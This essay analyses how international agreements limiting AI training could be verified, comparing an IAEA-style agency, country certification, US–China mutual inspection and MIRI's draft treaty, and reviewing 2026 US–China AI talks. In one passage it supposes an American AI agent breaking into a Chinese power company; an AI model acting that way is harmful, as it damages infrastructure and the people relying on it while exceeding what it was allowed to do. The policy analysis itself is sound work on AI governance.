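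States that wanted a pause before the equipment was ready could shut data centres down. In *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, David (in Somerville) (2026), who says he isn't an expert, thinks a treaty today would probably mean shutting them down and relying on inspectors and satellites. This is plausible because it is much easier to confirm that a building is using hardly any power than to find out what thousands of busy chips are doing. But the parties would lose the use of their existing AI systems, so they would give up far more than in a pause that only stopped new training.

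The burden of monitoring depends on the method. The readings that Rahman and Tajdari used add no noticeable burden, while a more detailed tool they discuss increases running time by at least 1,200%. According to Gargiulo and Kulp, external probes would need physical access and probably a permanent presence at each site. Astral Codex Ten guesses that Plan A's registration and inspections would raise chip prices by a few per cent, but gives no detailed estimate.

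### What states could do for themselves

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* sorts the methods by how much cooperation they need. Some need little or none from the suspected country, some need its permission, and others depend on rules about advanced hardware. A state can use the first kind on its own. The United States and China both have satellites and intelligence agencies that can look for large data centres, and exporting countries can trace the chips they sell. Countries without these means would have to trust someone else's findings.

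Power meters, probes and network monitors need the host's permission but not a central inspector. Two rivals could install them in each other's data centres, much as Washington and Moscow arranged for the sensor at the Soviet missile factory. They could also jointly build and guard the trusted data centre, whose computers would then do much of the checking otherwise left to a neutral inspector.

A central inspector would be useful for combining evidence held by different countries. A missing shipment may appear in one country's records, an unexplained source of heat in another's satellite images and a suspicious order for cooling equipment in a third's records. None of these would prove much alone, and the governments that hold them may not want to show them to each other. An inspector could also take reports from informants. An engineer who knows about a secret state programme can't safely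 report it to that state and may not want to betray the programme to a rival, but might be willing to tell an international body.

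## Who would inspect: proposals and existing arrangements for AI

Someone would have to install the power meters, re-run the training samples and protect an engineer who reports a secret programme. The main proposals assign this work to an international agency, to national regulators under an international auditor, to the two leading rivals, or to a coalition they lead.

| Design | Who inspects whom | Access | What follows a finding |
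|---|---|---|---|
| **Agency modelled on the IAEA** | International staff inspect member states' data centres | Declared sites, and others if the mandate allows | A board of member states decides |
| **Certification of countries** | International auditors assess governments, which inspect companies | Laws, regulators' records and interviews | The country loses its certificate, and members restrict trade with it |
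| **US–Chinese mutual inspection** | Each government inspects the other's data centres | Sites and equipment the two agree on | The accuser complains, then retaliates or leaves |
| **MIRI's draft agreement** | A coalition checks its members and watches outsiders | Chips, training runs and research | Members impose penalties and, as a last resort, use force |

### An IAEA for AI

In May 2023 three leaders of OpenAI, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for superintelligence. The authority they proposed would inspect any project above a set level of capability or computing power, require audits and restrict deployment. They said little about how it would check what happens inside a data centre, but later research on verification has supplied much of the detail. States would declare their large data centres and training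 runs, the authority's staff would check the declarations, and a board of member states would deal with any discrepancy.

The comparison with nuclear inspection is weak in several ways. The IAEA plans its work around 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, an amount from which a state might be able to make a bomb. No fixed amount of computing can serve as a similar threshold for AI, because developers keep learning to get the same results with less. A trained model, unlike uranium, can also be copied and taken out of the country on a few storage drives, so an inspector who discovers the training run a month late may be too late to contain the model.

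Even if inspectors could track chips as they track uranium, finding them would not be enough, because chips have far more lawful uses than highly enriched uranium.

A more serious difficulty is that the IAEA mostly inspects countries that have given up nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't oblige the five nuclear-armed states it recognises to accept inspections, and they admit the agency only to civilian facilities they choose. An AI agency would need to inspect the countries leading in AI first. The chemical weapons inspectorate is a better precedent, because the United States and Russia both let its staff watch them destroy their stockpiles. But they had already decided that they could do without those weapons, and neither the United States nor China has decided that about AI.

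The nuclear bargain also gave states help with peaceful nuclear technology in return for inspection. The obvious equivalent for China would be advanced chips. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that Washington should reject any deal that loosens chip controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. Such a deal would also make inspection harder, since inspectors would have more chips to track. Access to finished AI models might be a better offer, because the supplier could withdraw it after a violation.

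### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a less intrusive agency, the International AI Organization, which would certify countries rather than companies or individual AI projects. Each government would oversee its own developers, and the organisation would check whether that oversight met international standards. The proposal borrows from ICAO's work in aviation and from the bodies that deal with shipping and money laundering.

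Other countries would enforce the standards through trade. They could ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and refuse to sell those countries specialised hardware. According to *International Governance of Civilian AI*, certification could require both measures, so a member that continued such trade with an uncertified country would risk losing its own certificate.

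How well this works depends on who joins. Suppose, with invented figures, that proper oversight costs a country 3 a year and that losing access to the whole world market would cost it 10. The country gains from joining once the members account for more than 30% of that market. The United States has about a quarter of the world economy, and the European Union and China have about a sixth each. On these figures, any two of the three could start the scheme, but none could alone.

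The design suits a problem that involves many countries and private developers, where some governments lack skilled regulators. An auditor can discover that a regulator is weak, but is much less likely to discover that the government itself is running the forbidden project, because the officials who answer the auditor's questions work for that government. The proposal also covers only civilian AI, so a certificate would not rule out violations at a data centre on a military base. Trager and Harack later took up that harder problem in their 2025 report on verification.

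Some of the means of enforcement already exist, but there is no certifier. American chip controls aim to preserve an American lead, and China can't get them lifted by supervising its developers better. The controls therefore don't give China the incentive to do so that certification would.

### When two parties are enough

If only the United States and China limited training, they would probably inspect each other. They could adapt the routine from New START, which allowed each side up to 18 on-site inspections a year and had a joint commission to handle disputes. But 18 visits would be too few for AI. If each country declared 100 data centres and inspectors picked 18 at random, a site with hidden training would have only an 18% chance of a visit that year. Permanent meters would have to do most of the monitoring, and inspectors would visit to check that nobody had tampered with them.

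Each government has the experts to do its own checking, and with only two parties, a neutral agency would not reduce the number of inspections. It would also be hard to find staff both sides considered neutral, because most specialists in frontier AI work in one of the two countries or depend on their chips.

Two parties sometimes create an agency. In 1991 Brazil and Argentina, which had both run secret nuclear programmes, set up a joint body called ABACC. It sends Brazilian inspectors to Argentine plants and Argentine inspectors to Brazilian ones, and the IAEA inspects both countries as well. Neither country had satellites like those of the superpowers, so this case is a fairer test of whether having few parties makes an agency unnecessary. It suggests that the need for an agency also depends on how well the parties can monitor each other themselves. The two countries also wanted to reassure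 the rest of the world, which was unlikely to accept either one's word about the other.

That outside audience is the main reason to favor an agency for a wider AI agreement. Only two countries might need inspecting at first, but many others would want to know the result. Suppose every party insists on gathering its own evidence about both countries, and each foreign inspection team has a 2% chance of leaking secrets to someone who can exploit them.

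| Parties to the agreement | Foreign teams inspecting each leader | Chance that at least one team leaks |
|---|---|---|
| **2** | 1 | 2% |
| **10** | 9 | 17% |
| **100** | 99 | 86% |

A single agency would replace all these teams. Its staff would come from many countries, so its chance of leaking would probably exceed 2%. With ten parties, it would still be safer than separate teams as long as that chance stayed below 17%. With two parties, it would be safer only if it kept secrets better than the rival's own officials would. That is possible, and it is the best argument for a neutral inspector even in a deal between the United States and China.

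### MIRI's draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) combines the two approaches. The United States and China would lead a coalition that others could join. The coalition would stop dangerous advances in AI until development could proceed safely, while keeping current, safe applications available.

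The draft bans training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the limit in the earlier example. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, which are high-end Nvidia chips, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. At the speed assumed earlier, a cluster of 16 would need about five years to reach the banned amount. The low threshold for monitoring therefore makes small secret sites impractical for banned training, but it also means monitoring a great many ordinary sites.

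The draft also restricts research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify. Inspectors would therefore need to know what researchers were working on, and a government could reasonably fear inquiries into its universities and military laboratories.

Verification is central to the draft because the parties don't trust each other, and the theory would predict a strong inspector in that case. The theory covers the threat of force less fully. If a country expects an attack on any data centre that others consider dangerous, it has a reason to hide the location of its lawful ones too, just as Iran has a reason to hide the location of its uranium. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement doesn't yet exist.

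### Would a central body be too slow?

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) uses the history of other international regimes to weigh the case for a central organisation for AI. It lists efficiency and political power as advantages, and the disadvantages as the risk of a slow and brittle institution and the difficulty of getting countries to join one with strict rules.

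The history of nuclear inspection supports the worry about speed. Iraq's secret programme came to light in 1991, but the IAEA didn't adopt the Additional Protocol to correct the weakness it exposed until 1997. If an AI agency took six years to correct a weakness, its computing limit would probably be long out of date.

A treaty can reduce the delay by letting the organisation change technical rules itself. ICAO's council adopts aviation standards by a two-thirds vote, and they take effect unless most member states object. But ICAO lets a state declare that it will not follow a standard. An agreement to limit training couldn't let the leading countries opt out in this way, so they would probably want a veto over any change, which would bring back the delay.

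Relying on a single agency is brittle because, if it fails, there may be nothing to replace it. It may also fail by serving the interests of those it inspects. Many of the people who understand frontier training work for AI companies, and the agency would need money and intelligence from the most powerful governments. Rules can partly protect it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote to stop it, so a suspected state and a few allies can't block one. States can also keep using their own satellites and spies alongside the agency, as they do with nuclear weapons.

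Strict rules and wide membership conflict less for a training limit than for most treaties. A strict agreement between two countries that trained nearly all frontier models would achieve more than a vague one with 150 members. The conflict will grow if training becomes cheap enough for many countries to do it.

Cihon, Maas and Kemp conclude that much depends on how a central body is designed, and that committing to a bad design could be worse than leaving responsibility divided. Their argument supports giving such a body a narrow task at first and setting a date for review.

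### Regulators, auditors and testers

No existing arrangement sends international staff to check a government's own AI programme. The European Union has the strongest powers over companies. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models itself. It can demand documents and access to a model, and it can order a provider to take a model off the EU market. A panel of independent scientists can also alert the Commission to dangers. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the maximum fine is 3% of a provider's turnover.

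For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the full fine is €1.5 billion. If skipping safety work would save the company €300 million, that fine deters it only when the chance of incurring it is above one in five.

The Commission resembles a central inspector in that it is separate from the EU's 27 national governments and gathers evidence itself. However, it checks whether companies obey a law rather than whether states comply with an agreement, and the law exempts military and national security uses. It could fine an American developer for a model sold in Europe, but it couldn't tell China whether the United States was observing a pause.

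Rational design gives one plausible reason for the Commission's role. A member state might be lenient with a developer based in its territory, and the other 26 would find that hard to detect. Yet the same law leaves most other AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to national authorities, which face the same temptation. A simpler explanation is that only a few companies make the most capable models and few officials know how to test them, so building 27 teams would be wasteful.

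The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is much weaker. President Trump signed it with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that the companies agreed to police themselves, with internal controls and an external auditor. The accord is voluntary, and no other government is a party. The theory concerns agreements between states, but it partly applies here, because a company can gain from cutting corners where outsiders can't see, and that is a reason to bring in an auditor. The lack of any legal penalty fits Guzman's account better, since parties often prefer a promise they can break with little consequence. A foreign government would have no particular reason to believe an auditor that served American companies under an American accord.

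Other arrangements deal with testing. The United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and other governments launched an international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024. Its members compare test methods and run joint exercises, and the American and British institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release. The network has since taken a new name that stresses measurement and evaluation. China wasn't a founding member.

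The institutes belong to their governments, and the network has no power to enter a data centre, so it isn't a central inspector. The theory predicts this form when countries mainly want comparable results, as with the committees that write telephone standards. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes strengthening the network through a treaty under which the institutes would oversee audits of large AI projects and could pause any project whose risks were unacceptable. Developers and governments would then have a reason to hide things from the institutes, and an American institute's approval of an American model might no longer satisfy other countries.

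The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026 binds no government and gives nobody a right of access. At most, it can make a later agreement easier to reach by changing what leaders believe about the risks or about each other's fears.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China, the two governments that matter most for a training limit, have so far agreed to talk. Their first official dialogue on AI, in Geneva in 2024, achieved little. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. China Central Television reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng discussed AI as part of trade talks in September 2026.

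On 25 September the White House announced a regular dialogue with China and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, and Beijing confirmed both the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which differ mainly in Washington's use of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for the technology. Neither statement obliges a government to report anything. They contain no commitment for an inspector to verify, so the theory would predict that there is no inspector.

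The channel would need rules to be of much use. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor, Stephen Wu, who asks what counts as an incident and who will staff each end. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says both countries would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling each other. A government can't pass on incidents its companies haven't reported to it, so each country may need a domestic inspector before the two countries need a shared one.

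Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, went further in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. It argued that China and the United States should settle which incidents to report, how quickly, and what happens if one side fails to do so. Those terms would add a duty to report to what is otherwise only a telephone line, and the problem of concealed accidents would then arise.

Even a prompt call may not be believed. Suppose an American AI agent breaks into a Chinese power company and Washington says it was an accident. Washington would say the same if it had ordered the attack. To convince Beijing, it might have to hand over the agent's records, which could reveal how the system works or what else it was doing. Triolo expects how long the channel lasts to depend on how well it protects sensitive information. A neutral body that examined the records and reported only its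 conclusion could help, well before any agreement to limit training.

Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Countries can share such methods without inspecting each other. Xi Jinping called for closer coordination on AI safety when he met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next formal round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News.

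The most substantial result of the Shenzhen meeting was an understanding about military AI. Bessent said the next day that the two presidents had agreed that AI should never carry out a major military action without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks mentions this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

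The understanding is a hard case for the refined theory, which predicts strong monitoring for a promise that is both tempting to break and hard to check. It has no treaty text, no dispute procedure and no monitoring, the three features that Guzman says states often omit. The trade-off between transparency and security explains the omission at least as well. The leaders may also have wanted only to state a principle.

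Little in American politics suggests a move towards an agency. Trump said after the meeting that he and Xi both wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, but he has also said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, also quoted in The Straits Times, considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future.
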